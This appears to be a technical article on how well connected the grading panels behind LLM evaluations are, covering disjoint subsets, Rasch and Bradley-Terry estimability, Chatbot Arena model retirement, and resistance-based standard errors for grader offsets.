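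Economists usually avoid the problem by analysing only the largest component (He and Robin, 2026, *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression*). In the French payroll data, this would exclude about 16 percent of the workers and 36 percent of the firms. An evaluation team can do the same if the smaller components contain only a few responses, but for models A and B it would mean leaving out one of them.

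### How Facets reports the problem

Facets looks for disconnected subsets by default. Winsteps' *Subsets.txt* is a worked example in which two judges, called Avogadro and Brahe, rate three people's creativity, and two others, Cavendish and Davey, rate another four. All four judges use the same five items. On the first item, their ratings look like this:

| Judge | Anne | Betty | Chris | David | Edward | Fred | George |
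|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avogadro | 5 | 9 | 3 | | | | |
| Brahe | 6 | 8 | 4 | | | | |
| Cavendish | | | | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Davey | | | | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

When the analysis runs, Facets displays "Warning (6)! There may be 2 disjoint subsets", and the output file can list the judges and people in each subset. The example data also include a judge who rated only one person, on an item that nobody else used. That judge is disconnected from everyone else, but the listing on the help page contains only the two larger subsets. A separate component search is therefore worth running even if the software has its own check.

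Facets still prints a measure for everyone after the warning, and the subset labels next to the measures are easy to overlook. In another example from Winsteps, students 1 and 2 have measures of 0.09 and −2.25 on the log-odds scale and are both in subset 1, so the difference of 2.34 between them is meaningful. Student 11 has a measure of −0.45 but is in subset 2, so the difference of 0.54 between students 1 and 11 is not meaningful. The measures Facets prints are only one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well.

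Users can also switch the check off. The help page for this setting, Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*, suggests doing so to speed up later runs once the data have passed. Facets then warns only that it has bypassed the check. Skipping the check is reasonable if the data stay the same, but removing an unreliable judge or a batch of faulty scores between runs may also remove the only link between two groups, so the analyst should repeat the test after such a change.

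### Methods that return an answer without a warning

Unlike Facets, many programs give a complete set of estimates for a disconnected panel without warning. Even ordinary least squares can do this if the program solves the equations by successive approximation. Abowd and colleagues used such a method on the payroll data. They explain that it converges even though the solution is not unique, so they had to find the components separately.

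The problem is harder to notice with regularised methods because their solution is unique. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the sum of squares plus a penalty for large values and offsets. He and Robin prove that with positive penalties it always has a solution, even if the analyst has set no rule for the zero point. They propose it for networks that are connected but have weak links, where it can reduce the error of the estimates, but the calculation also works on a disconnected panel. With a very small, equal penalty on every value and offset, ridge regression on the original twelve scores puts model B 1.2 points above model A. Any other gap would fit the scores just as well, so the 1.2 comes from the penalty.

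Mixed-effects models, which treat the offsets as random draws from a common distribution, behave similarly. Abowd and McKinney (2023), in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research*, count it as an advantage that these models can estimate an effect for every worker and firm regardless of the graph's connectivity. But they acknowledge that the estimates' statistical properties still depend on connectivity.

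The same caution applies to Bayesian models, which *Skewed Score* recommends for evaluations that combine human and LLM graders. In its first examples, the human and the LLM judge score the same responses, so the scores determine the difference between the two graders. If they had scored separate responses, a model with proper priors would still produce an estimate and an interval for that difference, but the priors would determine how much of the gap in average scores was attributed to the graders and how much to the responses. The analyst has to run the component search before fitting the model, because the fitted results may look the same whether or not the panel is connected.

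## Extra conditions for pass-or-fail scores, pairwise votes and graders with different ranges

A connected grading graph guarantees a single finite answer if the scores follow the additive model. Many safety evaluations don't collect such scores. Graders may only mark a response as pass or fail, or pick the better of two responses, and some graders use the whole scale while others stay within a narrow band. In these cases, a connected graph can still lead to an infinite estimate, or to many estimates that fit equally well.

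### Pass-or-fail scores

The standard model for pass-or-fail scores is the Rasch model, which the many-facet model extends. It adds the response's value to the grader's offset, as before, but the sum gives the log-odds of a pass:

$$\ln\frac{P(g \text{ passes } r)}{P(g \text{ fails } r)} = v_r + b_g$$

Values and offsets are now in logits, the units of log-odds. A sum of zero means a 50% chance of a pass, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7.

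Suppose an LLM judge J and a human H both grade response $r$, and that their verdicts are independent once the response's value is fixed. Then

$$\frac{P(J \text{ passes}, H \text{ fails})}{P(J \text{ fails}, H \text{ passes})} = \frac{e^{v_r + b_J}}{e^{v_r + b_H}} = e^{b_J - b_H}$$

The value cancels, as it did when the analyst subtracted one score from another. Robitzsch (2026), in *A Note on Tutz's Pairwise Separation Estimator*, gives the same identity for test items, where the log of the ratio of the two counts estimates the difference in difficulty. Both counts come from responses on which the graders disagree, known as discordant pairs. A response that both graders pass may be a good one, so it carries no information about which grader is more lenient.

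Say that the judge and the human share 40 responses. The judge alone passes 12, the human alone passes 3, and they agree on the other 25. The estimated difference and its approximate standard error are

$$\ln\frac{12}{3} = 1.39 \text{ logits}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{3}} = 0.65$$

The judge has an 80 percent chance of passing a response that the human would pass half the time. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 logits, so that chance could be anywhere from 53 to 93 percent. Only 15 of the 40 shared responses contribute to the estimate, which makes the link weaker than the total suggests.

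Another 1,000 shared responses on which the graders agreed would not change the estimate or its standard error. But they would reduce the gap between the two pass rates from 22.5 percentage points to less than one, which could wrongly suggest that the graders have the same standard. *Two-Item Testing* (Benjamin Wright, 1998) gives a larger example, in which 1,000 people answer two questions. 221 people get only the first right and 81 get only the second right, so the first is easier by 1.0 logit. The other 698 people don't affect that figure.

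Some software overestimates the difference between two graders. Winsteps estimates all the parameters jointly, and its *Estimation bias correction* page warns that with only two pass-or-fail items, this method doubles the difference between them, however large the sample. If the items were two graders, a difference of 1.39 would become 2.77. Winsteps has a setting for paired data that halves the result. For $L$ graders, multiplying by $(L-1)/L$ is an approximate correction, but it is inaccurate if scores are missing, as they are on most panels. For two graders, calculating the log ratio directly is safer.

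### When all the disagreements go one way

Now suppose the judge alone passes 12 responses and the human alone passes none. The ratio is 12 to 0, and its logarithm is infinite. If $d$ is the judge's extra leniency, the probability that all 12 disagreements go the judge's way is

$$\left(\frac{e^d}{1 + e^d}\right)^{12}$$

This is 0.56 at $d = 3$, 0.92 at $d = 5$ and 0.999 at $d = 10$. It keeps rising as $d$ increases, so no finite value of $d$ fits best. The data rule out differences below about 1.3 logits at the 95 percent level (one-sided) but put no upper limit on the difference.

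With more than two graders, disagreements can form a chain. Here three graders each score two of three responses:

| Response | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | fail | | pass |
| Q | pass | fail | |
| R | | pass | fail |

Each pair of graders disagreed in only one direction. G3 was more lenient than G1 on P, G1 was more lenient than G2 on Q, and G2 was more lenient than G3 on R. Making any grader much more lenient than the others would contradict one of these verdicts, so the estimated offsets are finite, and here all three are equal. If G2 had failed R and G3 had passed it, the grading graph would be the same, but G3 would have been the more lenient grader in both of its disagreements, and its offset would have no finite estimate.

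The test for this uses a graph with one point per grader and an arrow from $g$ to $h$ whenever $g$ passed a response that $h$ failed. The offsets have finite, unique estimates if and only if the arrows lead from every grader to every other, directly or through other graders. Fischer (1981), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model*, established a condition of this kind, the complete connectedness of a directed graph, for tests with missing answers. The condition is necessary because such estimates do not exist when no arrow enters some group of graders from outside. In that case, nobody outside the group has passed a response that a member failed, so raising all the members' offsets together never makes the data less likely. If any arrow leaves the group, the fit keeps improving however far the offsets are raised. If none does, the fit stays the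 same, and the group's offset relative to the others is undetermined.

An analyst can't complete this test before grading begins, because the arrows depend on the verdicts. Until then, the analyst can only plan enough shared responses to make disagreements in both directions likely.

Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data* distinguishes data with no link between two groups, such as the experts and judges who scored models A and B, from data that link the groups but always favour the same one. The second problem is called a Guttman split, after the psychometrician Louis Guttman, and it can separate responses as well as graders. In an Olympic ice-skating dataset described in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, nine judges scored 80 performances. The top five received only 5.8s and 5.9s, and no other performance got more than 5.8. The scores show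 that those five were better but not how much better on the Rasch scale. Such splits are easy to miss. Linacre, who wrote the software, did not notice this one for ten years, although he had analysed the data many times.

The program's automatic check can also miss a split. In one of Winsteps' own examples, two people score only 0s and 1s on a pair of items and two others score only 2s and 3s, yet the program lists all four as comparable. Two warning signs are an unusually large gap in the estimates and slow convergence. The skating data needed more than 700 iterations to converge, while most datasets need about 20.

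The best remedy is to have the graders score more shared responses. Winsteps also suggests a quick fix, which it calls arbitrary, of adding invented records that connect the groups. For the judge and the human, these would be one response that only the judge passes and one that only the human passes. The counts become 13 and 1, and the estimate is 2.6 logits. Winsteps recommends very small weights for these records if they might distort the statistics, but in a split the weight determines the estimate. With a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises to 4.8 logits. A Bayesian prior on the offsets has a similar effect, so an analyst who uses either method should report how the estimate changes with the weight or the prior's strength.

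### Pairwise votes

In a pairwise evaluation, a grader sees two models' responses to the same task and votes for the better one. A grader's constant offset does not affect the vote because it adds the same amount to both scores. In the graph for these data, the points are models rather than graders, and a line joins two models if a grader has compared them. This graph shows whether the models can share one ranking, but not whether the graders would agree on what counts as a pass.

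The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

When a judge and a human disagree about a response, the probability that the judge passed it is $e^{b_J}/(e^{b_J} + e^{b_H})$, the same formula as for discordant pairs. Each disagreement therefore works like a match between two graders, and similar conditions apply.

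Ford stated the condition for pairwise votes in 1957. For every way of splitting the models into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes two ways this can fail. If nobody has compared models across the two groups, the graph is disconnected. If one group has won every comparison with the other, doubling the odds in its favour always improves the fit, so there is no best estimate. This is why a new model that has won all its votes has no finite score.

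A connected graph can even leave two models with no comparison at all. Suppose model M has beaten X and Y, and there are no other votes. Both losses could come from models of any strength below M's, so the votes support no conclusion about X against Y. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort every pair of models by following the chains of wins between them:

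| Chains of wins | Estimated probability that one beats the other |
|---|---|
| In both directions | Between 0 and 1 |
| In one direction only | Exactly 1 for the model at the start of the chain |
| In neither direction | Any value fits equally well |

The same procedure works for graders, with arrows from passes to fails instead of wins. It identifies which comparisons are sound, so the analyst doesn't have to discard the whole panel because of one extreme grader.

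A single tie between two groups can be enough to meet Ford's condition if it counts as half a win for each model, because this creates an arrow in each direction. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) note in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* that analysts often count ties this way, but they prefer the Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability.

### Retired models in Chatbot Arena

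Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous responses. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard's practice of retiring models could break the connections its ranking depends on. Several of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

One simulation used seven models with known strengths, from 1000 to 1450 rating points, and drew 2,000 votes in each of two scenarios. In the first, any two models could be paired, which produced a dense graph. In the second, restrictions on the pairings produced a disconnected graph. Chatbot Arena's own code returned a complete ranking from each set of votes. The ranking from the dense graph matched the true order of all seven models, but the one from the disconnected graph put four of them in the wrong places.

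Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had been "silently deprecated", meaning that the operators had cut their sampling rates to almost zero without listing them as retired. The official list of retired models had only 47. Retirement affected 89 percent of open-source models, 87.8 percent of open-weight ones and 80 percent of proprietary ones.

The simulation shows how a disconnected graph affects a ranking, but not that Chatbot Arena's graph was disconnected. Singh and colleagues chose which pairings to leave out, and wrote only that the real graph could become disconnected. Retiring a model stops new votes on it but does not delete the old ones. As long as the ranking includes those old votes, the graph stays connected unless new models are compared only with each other.

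Another of their simulations shows a more likely problem. Four models competed while the mix of tasks changed, and one of them, model D, retired halfway through. Model B beat D 90 percent of the time on the early type of task but only 20 percent on the later type. Retiring D changed the final order of the models. D's old votes still linked it to the others, but those votes reflected a different set of tasks.

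LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones. It disputed other findings, including the share of votes going to open models and the benefit of testing many versions privately before release. It did not dispute the count of 205 or respond to the simulation of disconnected graphs.

Later work supports the broader concern about removing models. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that removing an influential model and all its votes could reorder much of a ranking. This is more drastic than retiring a model but keeping its old votes. They also changed which model ranked first in a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes by dropping five carefully chosen votes.

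### Graders who stretch or compress the scale

The additive model assumes that a one-point difference means the same to every grader. A cautious grader might instead give 4 to a poor response and 6 to an excellent one, where another would give 1 and 9. To allow for this, each grader gets a slope $\lambda_g$ as well as an offset:

$$s_{gr} = \lambda_g v_r + b_g + \varepsilon_{gr}$$

A slope above 1 stretches differences between responses, and a slope below 1 compresses them. The offset $b_g$ is now the score the grader would give to a response of value zero. If the slopes differ, one grader can be more lenient than another on good responses and stricter on bad ones.

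One shared response is no longer enough to link two graders. Return to models A and B, and use H1's scores as the reference, with a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. Model A's average value is then 5. J1 gave model B an average of 8, and now also scores R2, which H1 gave a 6. Suppose J1 gives it a 9. Under the additive model, J1 is 3 points more lenient and the two models tie. With an unknown slope, the new score establishes only that $6\lambda + b = 9$, and many pairs of numbers satisfy that:

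| J1's slope | J1's offset | Mean value of B | Result | Score J1 would give R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | A better by 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Equal | 7 |
| 2 | −3 | 5.5 | B better by 0.5 | 5 |

All three rows fit the thirteen scores exactly, and each gives a different result. The last column shows how to choose between them. If J1 also scores R1, which H1 gave a 4, the two shared responses give the slope:

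$$\lambda_{J1} = \frac{s_{J1,R2} - s_{J1,R1}}{s_{H1,R2} - s_{H1,R1}} = \frac{9 - s_{J1,R1}}{6 - 4}$$

If R1's score is 5, the slope is 2 and model B is better by half a point. The two shared responses must differ in value, because otherwise the denominator is zero, and they should differ by a good margin to make the slope more precise. If J1's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and H1's are exact, the slope's standard error is 0.71 when the responses are 2 points apart and 0.18 when they are 8 points apart.

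The values and graders' parameters are now free up to two constants, the zero point and the size of the unit. Doubling every value and halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. With $R$ responses and $G$ graders, there are $R + 2G$ unknowns and two conventions, so the number of scores must satisfy

$$N \geq R + 2G - 2$$

Passing this count is necessary but not sufficient. The original panel has six responses, four graders and twelve scores, and $6 + 8 - 2 = 12$, so it passes even though its graph is in two pieces. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a similar count for several versions of a judge's prompt, each with its own slope and shift, and concludes that two versions are enough. The count works there because every version scores every response.

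For an incomplete panel, the rank test still applies, but to a different matrix. The row for each score has the grader's slope $\lambda_g$ in the response's column, the response's value $v_r$ in the grader's slope column and 1 in the grader's offset column. The rank must be $R + 2G - 2$. Before grading, the analyst can check the plan by filling in random values and slopes. Repeating the test with the estimates can then catch shared responses that turned out to have the same value.

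*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) has the same requirement in a different setting. Its LLM judge compares documents only within a search query, so each query has its own Bradley–Terry scale. Pass-or-fail criteria that apply to every query make these scales comparable. The proof assumes that each query has at least two documents with different scores. Under that assumption, everything is determined except one stretch and one shift shared by the whole system.

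Slopes are worth adding only if offsets alone don't account for the differences between graders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives each LLM judge a slope for how strongly it responds to the preference the judges share, and an offset for its tendency to favour whichever candidate is labelled A. But for the five LLM judges that Patel and colleagues compared, one offset each was nearly enough. These offsets differed by up to 1.10 logits. After correcting for them, a single judge could estimate a new model's score to within an average of about 0.13 logits of the full panel's estimate.

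Extra parameters also make estimation harder. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six LLM benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

### Scores at the ends of the scale

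A grader cannot give more than 10 on a 10-point scale, so a lenient grader's offset shrinks near the top. Suppose a human gives five shared responses 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and a judge that is 3 points more lenient gives them 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The average difference is only 1.8 points. A straight line fitted to the scores has a slope of about 0.4, so the judge appears to compress the scale, but this is only an effect of the 10-point limit. Shared responses from the middle of the scale avoid this problem. If there are too few, the analyst can model a 10 as "10 or more".

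The same problem is worse for pass-or-fail scores. A response that every grader passes has no finite value under the Rasch model, because a higher value would always fit better. Winsteps still prints a finite number for it, based on an added assumption. When a model passes everything in a safety test, the result therefore only puts a lower limit on how safe the model is.

If graders use a scale with a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5, and each has its own boundaries between categories, those boundaries absorb both the offset and the slope. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) studies whether a judge's errors are correlated with those of the reference graders. Adding reference graders who use such categories does not answer this question, because each adds its own unknown scale. The correlation can be estimated with at least three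 reference graders who give finely graded scores, even if the LLM judges still use categories.

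## Measuring how strong the links are

A panel is either connected or not, but connected panels differ greatly in how precisely their graders can be compared. The panel for models A and B passes the test with J1's score for R3 as its only link. A panel in which J1 and the experts scored 200 of the same responses would also pass.

To tell such panels apart, the analyst needs the standard error of the difference between two graders' estimated offsets. Under the additive model, this standard error depends only on the noise in a single score and the shape of the graph, so the analyst can compare grading plans before grading begins.

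### Scores as resistors

Tjur (1987), in *Block Designs and Electrical Networks*, showed how to get the standard error from the graph. Treat every score as a 1-ohm resistor that joins the grader to the response. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat b_g - \hat b_h) = \sigma^2 R_{gh}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of one score and $R_{gh}$ is the electrical resistance between graders $g$ and $h$. Tjur states the rule for treatments tested in blocks, but the model treats its two factors alike, so the rule also holds for graders.

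The rule works because estimates and electric currents obey the same constraints. Any linear estimate of $b_g - b_h$ is a weighted sum of the scores. The weights on each response's scores must add up to zero so that the response's value cancels. For the same reason, the weights on the scores from any grader other than $g$ and $h$ must add up to zero. The weights on $g$'s scores must add up to 1, and those on $h$'s scores to −1. If each weight is treated as a current from the grader to the response, these constraints become Kirchhoff's current law, with 1 ampere entering the network at $g$ and leaving at $h$, and no current building up in between.

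If the noise is independent from score to score, the variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Least squares gives the weights that minimize this sum. In a network of 1-ohm resistors, the heat produced is the sum of the squared currents, and current flows in the way that minimizes it. The weights therefore equal the currents when 1 ampere flows through the network. The heat then equals the resistance, so the variance is $\sigma^2$ times the resistance.

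The usual rules for circuits then give the variance in simple cases. Two graders that share one response are connected by two resistors in series, for a resistance of 2 ohms. If they share $m$ responses, they have $m$ such paths in parallel, and the resistance is $2/m$. Resistances along a chain add up, so if G1 and G2 share 20 responses and G2 and G3 share another 5, the resistance between G1 and G3 is $2/20 + 2/5 = 0.5$, the same as if they had shared four responses directly. The link between G2 and G3 contributes 0.4 of this, so the total would stay above 0.4 however many more responses G1 and G2 shared.

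Parallel routes show how least squares combines conflicting evidence. In one of Tjur's examples, translated to grading, each pair among three graders shares one response. The direct route from G1 to G2 has a resistance of 2 and the route through G3 has a resistance of 4, which together give

$$R = \frac{1}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{4}{3}$$

Two thirds of the current takes the direct route and one third goes through G3, and these shares are the weights on the two comparisons. If the direct comparison puts G1 two points above G2 and the comparison through G3 puts G1 one point below, the estimate is that G1 is $\frac{2}{3}(2) + \frac{1}{3}(-1) = 1$ point above G2.

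Adding a score never raises the resistance between two points, but it does not always lower it. If a third grader scores the same $m$ responses as the first two, the resistance between the first two stays at $2/m$, because no current flows through the third.

Tjur also shows that the variance of a fitted score, $\hat v_r + \hat b_g$, is $\sigma^2$ times the resistance between the response and the grader. This resistance can be used to find fragile links. It is exactly 1 when a score is the only connection between its grader and its response, as with J1's score for R3. It is also 1 when a response has a single score, but losing that score affects only that response.

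For a large panel, the analyst can compute every resistance at once from the pseudoinverse $L^+$ of the graph's Laplacian:

$$R_{gh} = L^+_{gg} + L^+_{hh} - 2L^+_{gh}$$

The rule assumes equal noise in every score. If some graders are noisier than others, each resistance should equal the noise variance of its score, and the total resistance is then the variance itself. The formula also does not account for noise that graders share, which is a harder problem. Two LLM judges built on the same model, for example, may misread the same response in the same way. Tjur also found no way to extend the network to three or more factors, so an analyst who fits models, tasks and graders together has to take the standard errors from the regression.

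### The precision of the gap between models A and B

The gap between the two models is a difference between averages, so the current has to enter and leave at several points. A third of an ampere enters at each of R4, R5 and R6, and a third leaves at each of R1, R2 and R3. The variance of the gap is $\sigma^2$ times the heat this current produces.

When J1 has scored only R3 from model A, the three currents first meet at J1, which produces $3 \times (1/3)^2 = 1/3$. The whole ampere then passes through J1's score for R3, which produces 1. A third of it leaves at R3, and the rest goes through the two experts to R1 and R2, which produces another 1/3. The total is

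$$\frac{1}{3} + 1 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{5}{3}$$

If J1 scores all three of model A's responses, the current splits equally among them and the total falls to $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$. To express these variances in points, the table assumes that the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 1 point. (The scores in the example fit the model exactly, so they can't supply a realistic figure.)

| Scores added to the original twelve | Variance of the gap, in units of $\sigma^2$ | 95 percent margin of error |
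|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| J1 on R3 | 1.67 | ±2.5 points |
| J1 on R2 and R3 | 0.92 | ±1.9 points |
| J1 on R1, R2 and R3 | 0.67 | ±1.6 points |
| All twelve missing scores | 0.17 | ±0.8 points |

With one added score, the auditor could estimate that the two models are equal and still be unable to rule out a 2-point advantage for either. More experts and more judges would not solve this. As long as J1's score for R3 is the only link, the estimated gap includes the full error in that score, so its variance cannot fall below $\sigma^2$.

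When J1 scores all of R1 to R3, no current flows through H1, H2 or J2. The estimated gap is J1's average for model B minus J1's average for model A. The experts' scores don't affect it, which is correct under the additive model but worrying if J1 favours one of the models.

### One number for the whole panel

A panel with 15 graders has 105 resistances, and an organiser may want a single measure of how strongly the whole panel is connected. MacKay and colleagues use an eigenvalue of a square matrix that has a row and a column for each response and each grader. For equally confident scores, the matrix has 1 everywhere on the diagonal and $1/\sqrt{n_r n_g}$ wherever grader $g$ scored response $r$, where $n_r$ is the number of scores the response received and $n_g$ is the number the grader gave. All other entries are zero. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero because the zero point of the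 scale can be chosen freely. The second smallest, $\mu_2$, is zero if the panel is disconnected, positive if it is connected, and 1 if several graders all score everything.

There is a shortcut that needs only one row per grader. Let

$$K_{gh} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_g n_h}} \sum_{r} \frac{1}{n_r}$$

where the sum runs over the responses that both $g$ and $h$ scored, or over all of $g$'s responses if $g = h$. If $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of this matrix, then $\mu_2 = 1 - \sqrt{\lambda_2}$.

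MacKay and colleagues use $\mu_2$ to limit the damage that wrong scores can do. If scores change by amounts $\Delta s$, and the weighted rule sets the zero point, then the value of response $r$ changes by at most

$$|\Delta v_r| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_r\,\mu_2}} \; \sqrt{\sum (\Delta s)^2}$$

The 2 disappears if the organisers fix the scale's reference value in advance. The same eigenvalue appears in the Bayesian analysis, where the least certain combination of values and offsets has an uncertainty proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mu_2}$.

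They illustrate the measure with three ways for four assessors to grade six items. In all three, each assessor grades three items and each item gets two grades, for twelve gradings in total. The resistances in the table follow from Tjur's rule, and the last column gives the bound when a single score is wrong by 1 point.

| Who shares what | $\mu_2$ | Variance of an offset difference, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Limit on the change in any value |
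|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair shares one item | 0.42 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| A ring in which neighbours share two items, then one, then two, then one | 0.18 | 0.83 to 1.5 | 2.3 points |
| Two separate pairs, each sharing three items | 0 | 0.67 within a pair, no limit between pairs | No limit |

The third arrangement is the original panel for models A and B. The auditor could have used the first arrangement with the same four graders and twelve gradings if every expert and judge had been able to grade both models.

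The bound describes a worst case, far from what usually happens. In the first arrangement, a 1-point error on an item moves that item's value by half a point and every other value by at most an eighth of a point. In the ring, the same error on an item that provides a single link also moves that item by half a point, but moves four of the others by a quarter of a point, in opposite directions on either side of the link.

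For models A and B, $\mu_2$ is 0.10 if J1 scores only R3 and 0.24 if J1 scores R1 to R3. These values are useful for comparing plans of similar size, but no single threshold suits every plan. Adding lines can even reduce the eigenvalue. In an example from Jochmans and Weidner, their equivalent measure is 1 for a star-shaped graph. Joining the outer points in a ring lowers it to about 1/3 when the graph is large, although no resistance increases. For a question about two particular graders or models, the resistance between them is a more direct measure.

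### A simulation with strong links

MacKay and colleagues tested calibration on 3,000 simulated items and 15 assessors. With only two or three assessors per item, estimating the offsets reduced the average error from about 10 points to about 6. The true values and the offsets both had a standard deviation of 15 points. The noise in a score had a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 15 points for high, medium or low assessor confidence, respectively.

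Weighting the scores by confidence removed about one more point of error. Fisher's method, which estimates the offsets but ignores confidence, also reduced the largest error in a run from about 45 points to between 30 and 35. Weighting made little difference to the largest error with two assessors, but it helped with six. The largest error was then about 25 points for plain averaging, about 20 for Fisher's method, and as little as 16 for the weighted method when half the assessments were highly confident. Beyond four assessors per item, the calibrated methods gained little on average.

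By a rough calculation, the improvement came from Fisher's method removing nearly all the error due to offsets, leaving the error due to noise. If the three confidence levels are equally common, the average noise variance is about 117. The average of two scores then misses the true value by about 6 points because of noise alone, and by about 10 points if the offsets are left in.

It could do so because such a panel has very strong links. If the organisers spread 3,000 items evenly over the 105 pairs of assessors, each pair shares about 29 items even with only two assessors per item. Many indirect routes also connect each pair, and the standard error of an offset difference is only about 1 point. The simulation is good evidence that calibration works on a densely linked panel, but a safety evaluation in which three experts share a handful of responses with one judge is not densely linked.

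### A grant panel with two scores per proposal

The second test used data from a university's internal competition for research funding. Eleven assessors graded 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal, and stated their confidence as high, medium or low. The university ranked the proposals by their average scores and funded the top ten. MacKay and colleagues altered the data to protect confidentiality while keeping its statistical properties, then compared the ranking by average score with two others.

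| Method | Proposals shared with the top ten by averaging | Sum of squared residuals | Log-evidence | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10 | 8,602 | −385 | 14.1 points |
| Fisher's method | 6 | 4,388 | −389 | 8.4 points |
| Calibration with confidence | 5 | 3,156 | −387 | 8.0 points |

Only four proposals were in all three top tens. One proposal tied for first under plain averaging, with 87 points, but dropped to fourth under Fisher's method and out of the top ten once the analysis included confidence. The rankings changed because the estimated offsets were large. Under Fisher's method they ran from −20.7 for the strictest assessor to +14.6 for the most lenient, and the panel's average score was 66.9.

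Comparing the residuals unfairly favours calibration, which has ten more free parameters than plain averaging with which to fit the same 86 scores. MacKay and colleagues therefore computed the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the scores under each model, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters. Plain averaging came out slightly ahead, by 4 in natural logarithms, or a ratio of about 55 to 1. That would normally be some evidence in its favour, but changing the prior distributions or the confidence weights changed which method won, so they drew no conclusion.

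The uncertainties are more useful for making decisions. If the uncertainty is 8 points, a proposal's true value has about a one-in-three chance of differing from the estimate by more than 8. The calibrated values in the top ten ranged from 88.8 to 75.6, so most of the funded places were within the margin of error. MacKay and colleagues consider only the top three proposals reasonably certain to belong in the top ten.

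They conclude that the panel needed better design and recommend planning the assessment graph well in advance. But better links alone would have had a limited effect. Under Fisher's method, the leftover noise in a single score has a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, so even the average of two perfectly calibrated scores would be uncertain by about 8 points. At that noise level, their formula for the typical uncertainty, averaged over proposals and assessors, implies that no arrangement of the same 86 gradings could have brought it below about 7.5 points. Getting much below that would have required more scores per proposal or less noisy assessors.

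In AI evaluations, a calibrated ranking should be reported with standard errors. A change in the models' order after calibration shows that the offsets matter, but whether the new order is reliable depends on the noise and the resistances.

### Why weak links exaggerate the differences between graders

Imprecise offsets also make the graders look more different from each other than they are. Each estimated offset is the true offset plus an error. The errors don't cancel when the analyst measures the spread, because squaring makes every one of them positive. On average,

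$$\text{estimated variance of the offsets} = \text{true variance} + \frac{\sigma^2 \bar R}{2}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average resistance over all pairs of graders. This is a version of a result in Jochmans and Weidner, who show that the excess equals the average error variance of the estimated effects.

For example, suppose ten graders with identical standards are arranged in a row, and each shares two responses with the next. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula gives an estimated variance of 1.83, so the offsets appear to have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With 20 shared responses per link, this falls to 0.4 points. An organiser seeing the first result might retrain or dismiss graders who had done nothing unusual, most likely those at the ends of the row.

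The grant panel has the same problem. The eleven offsets from Fisher's method have a variance of about 128. Even if the organisers had spread the 43 proposals as evenly as possible over the 55 pairs of assessors, estimation error would contribute about 31 of that on average. So roughly a quarter or more of the apparent variance in strictness is probably estimation error.

Labour economists have studied this effect most closely, because it changed their view of wage inequality. Many firms are linked to the others by only a few workers who changed jobs, so the estimated firm effects are noisy. Economists call the result limited mobility bias. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) reports that firm effects in five countries appeared to explain 12 to 24 percent of the variance in wages before correction, but only 5 to 17 percent after it.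 The data came from *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2020), which described the bias as severe.

The same errors distort the estimated relationship between the two sides of the graph. If the analysis overestimates a firm's generosity, it must underestimate its workers' ability, since the two estimates have to add up to the observed wages. In three of the five countries, the uncorrected estimates suggested that better-paid workers tended to be in lower-paying firms. After correction, the relationship was positive in all five. In a grading panel, this error would make lenient graders seem to have received worse responses, which an auditor could easily mistake for a fault in how the organisers assigned the responses.

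Jochmans and Weidner show how much depends on the network by calculating the bias for a simple model with equal noise in two networks. One links 11,945 teachers in North Carolina through pupils they shared, and the other links 365 British occupations through workers who had held more than one of them.

| | Teachers | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Second-smallest eigenvalue | 0.0039 | 0.3289 |
| Excess in the estimated variance, as a share of the noise variance | 0.35 | 0.06 |
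| True error variance divided by the usual approximation | About 2.5 | 1.03 |

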